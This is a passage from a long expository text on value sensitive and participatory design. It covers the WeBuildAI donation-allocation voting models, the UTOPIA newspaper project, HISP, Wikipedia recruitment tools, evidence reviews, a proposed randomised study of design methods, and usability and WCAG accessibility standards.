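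When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients. The system combines the rankings by the Borda count, which gives a recipient no points for last place, one for second to last, and so on. The participants also decided how much weight each group's votes should have, and on average gave the charity's staff the most. The dispatcher sees the highest-scoring recipients, with an explanation, and makes the final choice.

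Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on past donations. It would have sent more food than the dispatchers did to organisations in poorer areas with less access to food, without making volunteers travel noticeably further. Participants generally felt that their models represented their views, and the exercise made the staff aware of inconsistencies in their decisions. The results are encouraging, but they come from one charity and a small group of participants, and a simulation cannot show whether more people ate better.

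Arrow's theorem applies to the Borda count. Suppose three models rank the recipients A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. B wins with seven points to A's six, although three of the five models rank A first. If C then closes for the day, A beats B by three points to two, so the food goes to A instead, even though C was never going to receive it. This may not matter much for a single delivery, particularly when a dispatcher can overrule the result, but it would be harder to defend if the algorithm were allocating transplant organs.

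### Objections to adding up preferences

A vote total leaves out people's reasons. A patient who explains what a tattoo means to her might change the minds of others in the room, which a vote against it in a table cannot do. Participants in WeBuildAI discussed their views with researchers, but the models that vote on their behalf don't exchange reasons. Someone who learns that a distant shelter has lost its only other supplier might want to change their vote, but a model trained earlier can't account for this unless the shelter's situation is among its factors.

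Whoever sets the options limits what a vote can achieve. The heart patients could judge only eight mock-ups, and the models in Pittsburgh can be used to rank recipients but not to propose that the charity recruit more drivers. The weight given to each group's votes can also limit its influence. If staff have the most votes, a recipient organisation may take part in every stage and still have little effect on where the food goes.

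Aggregation can also repeatedly hurt the same minority. If most participants care mainly about travel time, a remote organisation could lose almost every vote, even though each decision looks reasonable by itself. Manders-Huits also argued, about VSD in general, that something isn't right just because most people prefer it.

Defenders of the approach can reply that a charity cannot hold a meeting about every donation of bread. The realistic alternative is a hurried choice by one dispatcher whose preferences nobody has examined. Voting models suit decisions like these, which are frequent, similar and fairly easy to correct the next day. They are much less suited to choosing a hospital's security system, because the hospital makes that choice rarely and patients may have to live with it for years.

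The charity could also protect minorities by using a value dam to rule out some allocations before the vote. The participants might agree, for example, that no organisation should go more than a month without an offer of food. The models would then vote only on allocations that follow this rule, and anyone with the delivery records could check whether the charity had broken it.

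## Designing and testing with the people affected

The heart patients in the implant study could judge only the mock-ups that researchers brought them. In participatory design, the people affected help invent the options and try them out before anyone builds the finished system. Many of the techniques come from UTOPIA, a project from 1981 to 1985 in which Nordic newspaper workers and researchers designed computer tools for laying out pages.

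### An alternative to the employers' systems

Newspaper make-up staff traditionally arranged the text and pictures on each page by hand from an editor's sketch. New computer systems let assistant editors lay out the pages themselves. Andersen's *UTOPIA and the Metainterface* describes how newspaper workers in the United States and Britain fought such changes. Pressmen at the Washington Post smashed new computerised presses in 1975. In Britain, Rupert Murdoch built a plant that could print newspapers without skilled printers, and 5,000 demonstrators tried to storm it.

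Nordic unions had more say over new technology, but few systems on the market suited them. *Designing Democracy* (Lundin, 2011) quotes the research programme of the UTOPIA project, whose founders argued that existing technology often made it impossible to meet union demands for meaningful work. Earlier projects such as DEMOS had helped unions respond to systems that employers had already chosen. UTOPIA's founders wanted the unions to develop a better system themselves, which local unions could ask their employers to buy once it was on sale.

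The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union started the UTOPIA project, and about fifteen people took part. Bødker, Ehn and colleagues report in *Co-operative Design* that five were union members and the others were researchers from Stockholm and Aarhus. Two Swedish government bodies provided most of the money, and Liber, a state-owned company, agreed to build a newspaper system from the project's specifications. Lundin thinks UTOPIA would probably not have happened without this public support.

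The union's aims did not suit every worker. Göransdotter (2024) points out that the union feared that tools almost anyone could use would devalue its members' skills and lower their wages. By pressing for tools that only experts could use, it effectively kept unskilled workers out of the trade. A low-paid typist who hoped to move into page design might have preferred the employers' version of the tools.

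### Why interviews and diagrams failed

The researchers began with the usual methods, interviewing graphic workers and drawing diagrams of existing and future systems. Ehn (1992) admits in *Setting the Stage for Design as Action* that these methods were not very successful.

The typographers could name their tools and list the steps of the job, such as picking up a column of text with the knife and lining it up on the page, but they could not put into words how to handle the knife or what made a layout good. Ehn borrows a comparison from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Someone who knows the height of Mont Blanc can state it, but someone who knows how a clarinet sounds cannot convey the sound in a sentence. A specification based on interviews contained only what the typographers could put into words.

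From 1982 the group built mock-ups. They made a mouse from wood and menus from paper, and used colour slides to show how the picture on a screen would change as someone worked. A typographer could then sit down and make up a page as if the system existed. He could explain that the screen had to be big enough for a double page, and demonstrate what he meant by cropping a picture. The designers could respond, for instance, that screens larger than 22 inches with very high resolution were extremely expensive.

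One mock-up was an empty cardboard box labelled "desktop laser printer". Such printers existed only in research laboratories at the time, and the typographers had never heard of them, so they would not have asked for one in an interview. But the box reminded them of the proof machine they had used in the days of lead type, and they could work out where a small printer would fit into their work.

Ehn credits the cardboard mock-ups with a breakthrough, but the group changed other things too. Designers and workers visited printing plants and trade shows together, and spent much more time teaching each other about their jobs. Nobody can say how well the mock-ups would have worked without these visits and lessons.

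In 1983 the project published a set of requirements for new technology, and unions used them in collective bargaining. Writing requirements made more sense once workers had tried out a possible system and knew what to ask for.

### What happened to the system

Several newspapers tested Liber's product, TIPS (Text and Image Processing System), and the Stockholm daily *Aftonbladet* used a pilot version of the image-processing part in production. Before the product was finished, Liber ran short of capital and sold the rights to a company interested mainly in image processing. The unions never got the complete page make-up system they had helped to design.

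Ehn blames the failure of UTOPIA's software on the limited money and technical expertise available in small countries, and on rivalry between the graphic workers and the journalists. Kyng lists three things a participatory design needs to reach the market: benefits for the workers and their employer, a company willing to build it, and enough buyers. UTOPIA lost the company building it, and the other two conditions were not assured either. In Kyng's account, meeting all three seemed to require a major union effort that included struggle, negotiation and education as well as design. More capital might therefore have saved the software without giving workers the jobs they wanted.

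Around 1984, the Apple Macintosh and affordable laser printers made some of what the UTOPIA researchers had imagined commercially available. Bødker and Kyng (2018), in *Participatory Design that Matters*, recall that the researchers tried to interest the unions in desktop publishing, but the unions cared only about newspapers. The work would also have been mostly teaching, which did little for an academic career.

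The project was more successful at spreading knowledge. All of the union's roughly 50,000 members received its final 48-page newsletter, which explained the new technology and what to demand from it. Lundin also cites an observer who found in 1990 that Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupations far more often than those in English-speaking countries. UTOPIA may have contributed, but strong unions and favourable laws could explain the difference on their own.

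### Three methods, step by step

UTOPIA's researchers and their colleagues later combined mock-ups with two other methods, future workshops and cooperative prototyping.

A **future workshop** helps a group decide what it wants to change. The writer Robert Jungk and his colleagues developed the method for citizens' groups, and participatory designers brought it into workplaces. It has three main phases:

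1. **Critique:** participants state everything that is wrong with the present situation. Each person speaks briefly, and a facilitator writes the points on large sheets of paper on the wall.
2. **Fantasy:** participants turn the complaints into wishes and imagine a future in which anything is possible. Nobody may object that an idea is unrealistic.
3. **Implementation:** participants pick the best ideas, ask what stands in their way, and agree who will do what next.

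An interviewer hears from one person at a time, usually about topics the interviewer has chosen. In a workshop, a nurse who thought she was alone in struggling with the ward's rota may find that ten colleagues have the same problem, and together they can demand a change. But their demand may lead to nothing if nobody with a budget has promised to respond.

A **mock-up session** starts with a real task, such as laying out tomorrow's front page. The team builds imitations of the necessary equipment from cardboard and paper, then asks someone who does the job to carry out the task and explain problems as they arise. The participants then alter the mock-up and try again. Because the materials are so simple, a worker can change it as easily as an engineer can. UTOPIA also used a box of cards to model how a newspaper might divide the work, which helped participants see whose job a new tool would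 affect.

Mock-ups reveal skills that people cannot describe, and practical problems such as a screen that is too small. They reveal little about speed or reliability, since a cardboard computer cannot crash. A mock-up can also appear to do things no real computer could, so someone with technical knowledge has to point out which ideas the team could build.

In **cooperative prototyping**, a user works with real software, preferably on real cases, with a designer alongside. When the user gets stuck, they find out why together. The designer makes small changes on the spot and leaves larger ones for the next session. This exposes exceptions that people forget to mention in an interview, such as a patient with two addresses. However, participants may improve the details of the first version without ever asking whether they need a different system.

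All three methods require a lot of time from the people involved. Ehn reports that most users found design work boring, sometimes so boring that they stopped coming. He adopts three conditions from the management theorist Russell Ackoff: taking part must make a difference, the results must be likely to be implemented, and the work must be fun. Designers can usually make the work fun by themselves, but the first two conditions depend on whoever controls the project.

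### Did the techniques travel without the power?

In 2000, Bødker and colleagues wrote that involving users early with simple prototypes had become a standard "to which most developers pay at least lip service". They thought developers who ignored it in practice mostly lacked time or understanding.

Some companies put participatory design into practice. Bang & Olufsen, Danfoss and Kommunedata had been the first Danish companies to set up usability laboratories, where specialists tested products. With the researchers' help, they began to study products where people used them and to bring users, designers and usability specialists together. Kommunedata's specialists left the laboratory so often that colleagues reportedly wondered whether it still existed. The methods were also used outside the workplace, as in the KidStory project, where schoolchildren in Sweden and England made mock-ups of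 storytelling machines with adult researchers. Part of one mock-up became a working sound and image recorder.

Critics such as Bansler and Kraft had predicted that managers would adopt the workshops and leave out the bargaining rights. Bødker and colleagues largely confirm this, and admit that they had "become more of designers than of politicians". They explain that participation is a way to learn as well as a form of democracy. A manager who doesn't want to share power may still want to know why the booking clerks hate the new screen.

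Workers can benefit from this arrangement. According to Bødker and colleagues, the unions of the early 1980s won new laws and agreements but did little to make work more rewarding. By 2000, unions were weaker, yet production had changed in much the way they had once proposed, with top management's support. Kyng describes iHospital, a project in which researchers and hospital staff designed a system for coordinating surgery. An independent assessment found that the system improved the use of resources and the working environment.

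The complaint is therefore right about control but too pessimistic about working conditions. The difference matters most when interests conflict. Surgeons, nurses and managers all gain from knowing which operating theatre is free. But if the hospital later used the same records to decide which nurses to dismiss, having helped design the screens would not give the nurses a way to stop it.

### Bødker and Kyng's criticism of their field

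In 2018 Susanne Bødker and Morten Kyng, who had both worked on UTOPIA, argued that participatory design had come to focus too much on small issues. In their view, researchers ran short projects with groups they found sympathetic, avoided conflict with powerful opponents, and accepted existing technology such as Facebook instead of building alternatives. Researchers had also reduced politics to treating participants fairly. Their projects produced publications but often left participants with nothing they could use once the funding ended.

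Bødker and Kyng judge UTOPIA by the same standard. It was a success for the researchers, who could publish their new methods, but a major failure for the unions, which had wanted a system that newspapers could buy.

Some participatory design researchers want their colleagues to become activists who take sides and work with partners on issues that matter to those partners. They also propose putting working prototypes into daily use. People can discuss a mock-up, but a working prototype can also help them do their jobs, which gives them a reason to stay involved. As they gain experience, they can change both the software and their own routines. In Denmark, health staff and researchers used this approach to develop telemedicine for women with complicated pregnancies.

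Another remedy is to build alliances beyond the immediate users. FabLab@school, a Danish project, introduced digital fabrication, such as 3D printing, into schools. Teachers could try out lessons, but parliament made the school laws and local authorities set the budgets, so the researchers also worked with pupils, parents, officials and politicians. By 2018 the project had involved 44 schools and an estimated 12,000 pupils, and was helping to develop a national elective course.

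Bødker and Kyng also want projects to scale up, because a good system in one clinic does little to change a national health service. They acknowledge that scaling up makes democratic control harder. Twenty nurses can discuss a design in one room, but 20,000 need representatives, rules and a way to settle disagreements between hospitals.

The criticism is persuasive, partly because it comes from insiders and agrees with several other reviews of the field. The evidence for the remedies is weaker. Bødker and Kyng draw them from three projects they admire, and the paper thanks colleagues from two of these. They do not examine projects that built alliances and working prototypes but still failed. Following their advice also takes years of commitment, which few research grants cover.

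### Recruiting Wikipedia editors

Participatory methods can also shape an algorithm that makes recommendations to a large community. On Wikipedia, the number of active contributors has fallen since 2007, partly because fewer newcomers stay. WikiProjects, groups of volunteers who improve articles together, can help newcomers settle in. *Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design* (2018) explains why matching newcomers with projects is difficult: the English edition had about 2,000 WikiProjects and an average of 38,628 new editors a month.

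*Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool that recommends new editors to WikiProjects, designed with a method that draws on both VSD and participatory design. The team first studies the stakeholders' values and goals, then builds a prototype based on what it learns. It works out with the community how to introduce the tool, improves it in response to feedback, and evaluates the results.

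*Value Sensitive Algorithm Design* (2018), a summary by the GroupLens research group, gives two reasons for involving people early. First, experts and laypeople often resist algorithms, even when the algorithms predict more accurately than humans. Second, algorithms trained on past decisions can repeat the prejudice in them. For example, a recruitment tool that learned only from existing members might keep recommending people who resemble them.

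Zhu and colleagues use three measures: whether stakeholders accept the algorithm, how accurate it is, and how it affects the people concerned. *We Need a Woman in Music* (2022) notes that earlier Wikipedia algorithms scored well on accuracy but conflicted with the community's policy "please do not bite the newcomers". A recruitment tool could cause a similar problem if it correctly identified promising beginners but overwhelmed them with invitations.

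The tool could fail on any of the three measures, so this approach improves on methods that end with a list of values. But Zhu and colleagues present the project as an illustration of their method. No second team built a recruitment tool for the same WikiProjects without consulting anyone, so there is no comparison to show how much the consultation improved the result.

*Keeping Community in the Loop* (2020) later applied the same approach to ORES, a machine-learning system that predicts the quality of Wikipedia edits. Stakeholders wanted ORES to reduce the work of maintaining the encyclopedia, but they also wanted people to make the final decisions. These aims can conflict, because a program that reverses bad edits on its own saves the most work. Unlike most users of a recommendation system, Wikipedia's volunteers can debate such a choice in public and change their own tools and policies.

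### When the researchers leave

Researchers usually leave when the grant runs out, and somebody else then has to pay for repairs, train new users and decide what to change. Kyng's hospital project and Dragon, a booking system that researchers designed with staff at the Maersk shipping line, both led to working products. Bødker and Kyng report that new organisations took over as the prototypes became products, and ordinary commercial interests replaced user participation and democratic aims. The staff therefore lost their influence over the next version of a system they had helped to design.

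To prepare for their departure from the Aarhus labour inspectorate, the researchers held workshops for all employees, gave them access to prototypes and published a newsletter, so that knowledge would spread beyond the participants. In 2000, Bødker and colleagues wrote that these methods still strongly influenced the organisation, but they were less sure that anyone would continue the long-term planning. Employees can retain what they learned after a project ends, but they still need the authority to act on it.

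A group that runs its own affairs can still depend on someone else's software. Bødker and Kyng describe a Danish food community that grew to about 900 members, who distribute local organic produce among themselves. Like many such groups, it came to rely on Facebook. Several food communities tried to develop a shared platform, but they had little money and each wanted control over its own system.

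The Health Information Systems Programme (HISP) has lasted much longer. It began in 1994 in three health districts in Cape Town, where South African health researchers and anti-apartheid activists worked with Norwegian researchers from the participatory design tradition. The apartheid government had divided health services by race and managed them centrally. The partners wanted local health workers to be able to collect and use their own data, for example to see how many infants had been vaccinated against measles.

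The developers released new versions of the software every week or every day, so health workers could respond to a working system. South Africa adopted the software nationally in 1999, and other countries including India, Kenya and Vietnam later tested or adopted it. HISP South Africa became an independent non-profit organisation. By 2018 it had more than 50 full-time staff and had trained several hundred health workers. The University of Oslo still manages the core software.

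HISP survived because it had permanent staff, continuing funds, training courses and open-source code, which anyone may use and modify. A district nurse can use the data to argue for more vaccines, but she still depends on developers in Oslo to maintain the program, and a health ministry usually decides whether to adopt it.

The Danish foundation 4S has governed open-source telemedicine software since 2013. Most of its board members are public health managers. Software architects have their own group, and health staff discuss treatments and software in separate forums, where patient organisations have a smaller role. This arrangement keeps the software under public control but gives patients less say than managers.

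Open-source code did not protect 4S from competition. A private company developed closed versions of the foundation's software with new features, and did not share its improvements. Some regional and local authorities then reconsidered whether to use open or closed software. Health staff responded by demanding more democratic control over how the authorities develop and use the technology. The foundation could keep its own code public, but it still had to persuade those authorities to choose it.

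## Checking whether the methods work

A health authority choosing between the 4S foundation's telemedicine software and a private company's would want to know whether participation makes a product better. Reviews of many projects and studies that compare different methods provide better evidence than success stories. Success stories can't show whether it does, because researchers are more likely to write up projects that went well, and the same teams might have done just as well with ordinary methods.

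### Reviews of value sensitive design

For *Twenty years of value sensitive design*, Winkler and Spiekermann (2018) searched four online libraries for academic work on VSD from 1996 to 2016 and added the papers listed on the Seattle laboratory's website. They found 229 publications and could read 219 of them. Of these, 106 belonged to neighbouring fields and used none of VSD's three investigations (conceptual, empirical and technical). Another 63 only analysed what particular values mean, 22 worked on individual methods, and 11 proposed extensions to the approach. The remaining 17 used all three investigations together to develop a technology.

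A young field can reasonably produce more theory than products. What the 17 projects reported about their own methods is more worrying.

| What the project reported | Projects out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Technical measures that address the values | 17 |
| Empirical methods in enough detail to repeat | 11 |
| Possible harms and benefits to stakeholders | 9 |
| Demographic data on the stakeholders who took part | 7 |
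| That values might conflict | 7 |
| Going back to an earlier investigation (iteration) | 4 |
| A specific or repeatable way of identifying stakeholders | 3 |
| A structured method for dealing with conflicts | 1 |

All 17 projects got as far as the product, which is to VSD's credit. But in 11 of them, the researchers chose technical measures by matching known features to values, such as encryption to security, and relied mostly on what they already knew. Winkler and Spiekermann could not clearly tell how any of the projects had worked out what a value meant. The only structured method used to resolve conflicts was value dams and flows. Six other projects recognised a conflict, but it is unclear how the teams resolved it.

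The lack of iteration matters because teams often learn what a value requires only by trying something out, as the cookie team did with minimal distraction. Seven of the 17 projects also went straight from conceptual to technical work and checked the values with people afterwards.

The 17 papers are thin evidence that VSD works outside the place where its inventors developed it. The reference list shows that Batya Friedman or Alan Borning, two of VSD's founders, co-wrote nine of them, including three of the four that reported iteration. This is partly because the search included their laboratory's own list. Other people took the whole method through to a technology in only eight papers in twenty years, and only one of those reported going back to revise earlier work.

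These figures describe what researchers wrote down, which may be less than what they did. Some of the papers are only a few pages long, and companies rarely publish their design work. But unreported steps don't help a newcomer who is trying to repeat a project.

In *A systematic review of almost three decades of value sensitive design*, Gerdes and Frandsen (2023) examined what happened to the technical investigations. According to *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, a review published in February 2026, they concluded that researchers frequently neglect them. The 2026 review did not find the same neglect in work on AI. Of 474 studies published between 2000 and 2024, it kept 37 that applied VSD to an AI system, and 21 of these included all three investigations. But many described the technical part only in vague phrases such as "prototype developments", and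 only one of the 37 reported iteration.

That last figure is probably too low. The reviewers excluded projects that modified VSD, so they may have missed teams like the one behind the Wikipedia recruitment tool, whose method includes revising the tool in response to feedback. They also describe several teams that refined prototypes after hearing from users, which some readers would count as iteration.

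Software engineers who have never used VSD run into similar trouble. *Exploring ethical values in software systems* (Alidoosti, Lago and colleagues, 2025) closely studied 85 articles on ethics in software engineering, selected from 623, and found that the field still struggles to identify indirect stakeholders, resolve conflicts between values and turn values into working designs. These difficulties may therefore come from the task itself as much as from VSD, though VSD's founders developed it to help with this task.

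### Does involving users produce better systems?

Participation has a much larger body of evidence. Most of it comes from research on whether organisations get better information systems when future users help develop them. *A systematic review on the relationship between user involvement and system success* (Bano and Zowghi, 2015) covers 87 empirical studies published between 1980 and 2012. User involvement contributed to success in 52 of them and had a negative effect in 12, and the other 23 were inconclusive. Bano and Zowghi concluded that involvement generally helps but can cause more problems than it solves if a company manages it badly. They found too little evidence to say which users should take part, how much, or at what stage.

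Counting studies in this way gives a small survey the same weight as a large one, and doesn't show how big the effect is. *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development* (He and King, 2008) addresses this with a meta-analysis, which pools the statistical results of 82 studies. It estimates that participation has a minimal to moderate benefit, with more effect on people's attitudes to a system and their use of it than on productivity. For example, nurses who helped to choose a rota program might like it more without saving any time.

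Greater satisfaction is hard to interpret. Participation may raise it because users tell designers things that improve the system, or because people feel that a system they discussed is partly theirs. A company could create that feeling with friendly meetings that change nothing. Sherry Arnstein would have placed such meetings near the bottom of her ladder of participation. Productivity is harder to fake, but it is mainly the employer's measure of success. A union might care more about whether its members kept control of their work.

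A correlation between participation and success also does not show that participation caused the success. Researchers often ask the same people, in one questionnaire, how much they took part and how good the system is, and someone who likes the result may remember having had more influence than they did. A company may also call users in because a project is already failing, which would make participation look harmful. And competent managers may both consult their staff and run projects well, so the two would go together even if consultation achieved nothing.

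Researchers have also used "involvement" to mean different things. In 1989, the management researchers Henri Barki and Jon Hartwick proposed using "participation" for what users do during a project and "involvement" for how important and personally relevant they think the system is. An employee can care a great deal about a new payroll system without attending any meetings about it. Studies that mix up participation and involvement are difficult to compare.

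Most of what these studies measure falls short of participatory design. The users are usually employees, sometimes managers, who answered analysts' questions, sat on a project committee or approved a specification. They seldom had the support of a union study group, months to work with mock-ups, or the right to refuse the system. Studies of installed systems would also leave out UTOPIA, because the newspaper workers never got the complete product they had helped to design. The evidence supports the claim that consulting users tends to help somewhat, but these studies have hardly examined whether sharing power with them helps more.

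### Value-based planning compared with ordinary planning

An experiment can avoid some of these problems, because the researchers decide who uses which method. In *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) compared planning based on ethical theories with product roadmapping, in which a company plans the features and technologies it will add to a product over time. Roadmapping is a fair example of normal practice, since 89% of product managers in one survey said they maintained a roadmap.

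The comparison used the 71 students who had looked for values in a courier app, a smart teddy bear and a telemedicine service. Before studying any ethics, they had about six hours of lectures on innovation planning and drew up a product roadmap based on technical trends, competitors and what customers might need. Some weeks later, after another six hours of lectures, they answered the three questions about consequences, virtues and duties. Bednar and Spiekermann did not count an idea from this second round if it was already in the roadmap. The telemedicine students worked in 18 teams, so the averages below cover 36 individuals and 18 teams.

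| Average per student or team | Product roadmap | New ideas from the ethical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harms | 0 | 10.0 |
| Stakeholder groups mentioned | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Ideas about values | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Kinds of value covered, such as social or economic | 2.1 | 4.3 |

None of the 54 roadmaps mentioned any possible harm, although one of the products was a toy that could record small children. This finding is more useful as evidence about roadmaps than about ethical theory, because the question about consequences required students to list harms as well as benefits, while the roadmap exercise focused on technology, competitors and customers. The students might have given many of the same answers if a lecturer had simply asked, "Who could this hurt?"

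The students also did more work in the ethical exercise, which consisted of three analyses instead of one. Its 17.8 value ideas come to 5.9 per analysis, close to the roadmap's 5.4. The per-analysis figure slightly understates what the ethical questions produced, since repeated ideas did not count, but it suggests that extra time and prompts explain part of the difference.

Every student did the roadmap first, so they knew the product better by the time they reached the ethical questions, though they may also have used up their most obvious ideas. Bednar and Spiekermann acknowledge that their statistical tests should be interpreted with caution because the order was not randomized. Spiekermann also helped develop the ethical approach, so a replication by people with no stake in that approach would be more convincing.

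The roadmap's one advantage was that it produced more technical value ideas, such as security and ease of use. These made up about 62% of its ideas (roughly 180), compared with 5% of those from the ethical questions (roughly 60). Bednar and Spiekermann sensibly recommend using the two together.

The experiment's greatest limitation is that it measured ideas, not whether teams could build them into a product. Bednar and Spiekermann treat every value idea as potentially relevant to the product, but a team with 18 values on its list might struggle to choose between them and protect none of them well. A team that thought of only three values and built them all into the product could do better.

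### The defence that VSD is not a recipe

VSD's founders have replied to critics who expect everyone using it to follow the same steps. In *Value sensitive design as a formative framework*, Hendry, Friedman and Ballard (2021) distinguish three kinds of design framework. A prescriptive framework, such as the IEEE 7000 standard (then still in draft), lays down steps to follow. A descriptive framework records what designers do. VSD is the third kind, a formative framework, which guides designers' attention and judgement within certain limits but leaves the order of work to them.

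Every VSD project must address the interests of both direct and indirect stakeholders, but deciding how to do so takes practical skill. A designer may use Envisioning Cards, a formal stakeholder analysis or another method that suits the situation. Experience can change the theory. VSD used to define stakeholders by their role, but debates about systemic racism in the United States led the researchers to consider people's identities as well.

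Hendry and colleagues compare VSD to a compass, which gives a reliable direction across unfamiliar country. They reasonably warn that an approach that is too specific may not fit the situation and can do more harm than good. For example, a procedure written for office software might tell a team to interview the users, which would be poor advice for a heart implant if the patient is unconscious when the emergency doctor needs access.

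The reply is right about one condition for a transferable practice, that different teams should reach similar results. Two good teams might build quite different products to protect privacy, as in van de Poel's example of a health app, and neither should be marked down for that. A fair comparison would check whether both products stop an employer from reading an employee's medical records.

But a method that depends on judgement can still be tested. Doctors run randomised trials of surgery and psychotherapy, even though surgeons and therapists differ in skill and adapt to each patient. Hendry and colleagues say that accounting for values systematically can lead to technologies that do more good and less harm. Researchers can check that claim by looking at results, without requiring everyone to work in the same way. Jacobs and colleagues observe that the VSD literature mostly describes the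 three investigations by what practitioners should aim to achieve. A natural test is how often they achieve it.

Published projects also fall short of VSD's own minimum, which is to consider how the technology could harm or benefit direct and indirect stakeholders. Only nine of the 17 projects in Winkler and Spiekermann's review reported doing this. This criticism holds even if VSD isn't meant to be a step-by-step procedure.

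Deciding what to blame when a project fails is harder. Hendry and colleagues say that being faithful to VSD's commitments means engaging with them critically, and an observer can't easily recognise that. In Friedman and colleagues' list of grand challenges, Friedman and the philosopher Pieter Vermaas ask whether a failure comes from the method, an unskilled designer or a badly framed project. If supporters can always blame the designer afterwards, no failure will count as evidence against VSD. They could avoid this by stating in advance how much training a competent user needs, then checking how people with that training perform.

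Friedman and Vermaas also want researchers to collect examples of failed projects alongside successful ones. This would help designers see where VSD tends to fail, but finding out whether it fails less often than ordinary design would require comparing the two.

### A study that could settle the question

Friedman and Vermaas suggest several ways to evaluate VSD as a whole. Researchers could show that it works in many fields, that stakeholders find its results more acceptable than those of standard design, or that it succeeds on projects where standard design has failed. Rescuing failed projects would prove little without a control group, because a second attempt often goes better whatever method the team uses. The comparison with standard design is the most promising, especially if researchers assign teams to methods at random.

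Suppose a team is designing a scheduling app for home-care agencies that tells care workers which clients to visit and tracks whether they arrived. The app could make clients safer, but it could also let managers track workers during their breaks or cut their hours without explanation. Care workers and schedulers would use the app, and it would also affect clients and their families.

Researchers would randomly assign design teams to four groups, all with the same brief, budget and deadline:

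| | Designers make the final decisions | Care workers and clients share the final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planning, plus one question about possible harms | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| VSD | Group 3 | Group 4 |

This arrangement tests VSD and shared decisions separately. It includes the question about harms because of Bednar and Spiekermann's experiment. If a team can get the same benefit from a single question, companies don't need to pay for the full method.

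The study would need about 128 teams to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between teams that used VSD and teams that did not, at the usual 5% significance level. With 52 teams, it would reliably detect only a large difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. In each group, half the teams should be experienced in the method they are using, and half should be newcomers with a fixed amount of training.

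Before the draw, an agency would have to sign an agreement to accept what the care workers and clients decide within the budget. Otherwise, groups 2 and 4 would test only workshops, and the results would not show the effect of sharing power over decisions. Teams in every group should also be free to recommend that nobody build the app, or that the agency drop the tracking, because a fixed brief would rule out some of the best answers.

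When the designs are finished, one software company would build them all to the same standard, so that differences in programming skill don't affect the results. Someone would then have to remove any wording from the documents that reveals the method, such as the heading "stakeholder values". Panels of care workers, clients, managers and privacy specialists would rate the designs without knowing which method produced them. Each panel's ratings should be reported separately, because an average could hide disagreement between groups such as managers and care workers.

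Independent testers would also check each product against requirements that the teams had never seen. They could test, for instance, whether the app records a worker's location after the shift ends, whether a worker can find out why their hours changed, and whether a client can refuse to have visits logged. The researchers would publish these tests in sealed form before the study began, so that nobody could adjust them to suit the results.

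In the last stage, agencies would use the products. Researchers could randomly pick eight designs from each group and randomly assign the 32 apps to 32 agencies. Over a year they would record missed visits, complaints, staff turnover, the time people spend on the app, and how often workers bypass it. They would also interview clients and relatives, who might suffer from a bad schedule without opening the app. With only 16 agencies on each side of a comparison, researchers would detect only very large effects, of about one standard deviation, but they could still find problems that the panels had missed.

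If experienced VSD teams did well but trained newcomers did no better than the ordinary teams, VSD would be a craft that people learn by working with experts, much as Hendry and colleagues describe it. If the newcomers also did well, and their products varied little in quality, VSD could reasonably be called a transferable engineering practice. If neither group did better than the teams with one extra question, companies would not need to pay for VSD. If shared decisions raised satisfaction but made no difference to the hidden tests, that would match the pattern in He and King's meta-analysis. This last result would matter to people who promote participation as a way to make better products, but not to those who defend it as a right.

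Such a study would be expensive, and testing one app in one industry would not show whether the methods work in hospitals or factories. Lecturers could run a much cheaper version in one semester. They would randomly assign students to use a roadmap, a roadmap with one question about harms, or the three ethical questions. Every student would get the same amount of time, and strangers would rate the resulting product plans without knowing who used which method.

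## Why some values became standard engineering practice

Companies began testing their products for usability, accessibility and privacy without waiting for randomised trials. All three started as broad ideals about how technology should treat people and now have published standards and specialist staff. VSD and PD have had much less effect on ordinary product development.

### Usability

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines usability as how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily particular people can achieve particular goals with a product in a particular setting. Testers can measure effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. For example, a town council could ask 20 residents to renew a parking permit on its website, and record how many succeed, how long they take and how many mistakes they make. It could then measure their satisfaction with a questionnaire.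 Testers often use the System Usability Scale, which converts ten answers into a score from 0 to 100.

If the council decided beforehand that 90% of residents should succeed without help, and only 17 of the 20 do, the page fails. The sample is small, so the success rate among all residents could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. But if the other three all got stuck on the same menu, the designers know to fix that menu.

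ISO 9241-210, the international standard for human-centred design, describes the design process around such tests. The team studies the users and their setting, specifies what the users need, produces a design and evaluates it. If the evaluation reveals a problem, the team returns to an earlier step. Like IEEE 7000, the standard sets no minimum result, so a company could follow it and still sell a poor product.

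Usability spread anyway, because the companies paying for it usually benefit. An online shop loses sales when customers can't find the checkout. Regulators also want evidence of usability where a mistake could kill someone. The US Food and Drug Administration advises makers of devices such as insulin pumps to run a final test with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users.

Usability tests are less repeatable than their numerical results make them seem. In 1998 the Danish usability specialist Rolf Molich and his colleagues had nine teams independently evaluate Microsoft's Hotmail. Of the 310 problems the teams found, about three quarters appeared in only one team's report. Usability testing, like VSD, therefore gives different teams different results.

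Usability measures also don't show whether a task is good for anyone. A cookie banner that got everybody to press "accept" within a second would score very well on success and speed. Parents testing an app for tracking teenagers might give it top marks, but the test would not include the teenagers being tracked.

### How accessibility became a set of numbers

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published the first Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) in 1999 and reorganised them in 2008. The newer versions are structured much like a values hierarchy. Four principles are at the top: people must be able to perceive, operate and understand the content, and the content must be robust enough to work with tools such as screen readers, which read pages aloud. Each principle has guidelines, such as providing a text alternative for images, and each guideline has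 success criteria that a tester can check. The criteria have three levels. A page conforms to level AA, the usual legal target, if it meets every criterion at levels A and AA.

One AA criterion requires ordinary text to have a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 against its background. The tester finds the relative luminance of the two colours, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and calculates:

(L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)

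L1 is the luminance of the lighter colour, L2 is that of the darker, and the 0.05 allows for stray light on the screen. Black on white gives 1.05 / 0.05 = 21, the highest possible ratio. A medium grey with a luminance of 0.181 on white gives 1.05 / 0.231, or about 4.54, and passes. The next lighter grey a standard screen can show gives 4.48 and fails, because the rules do not allow rounding.

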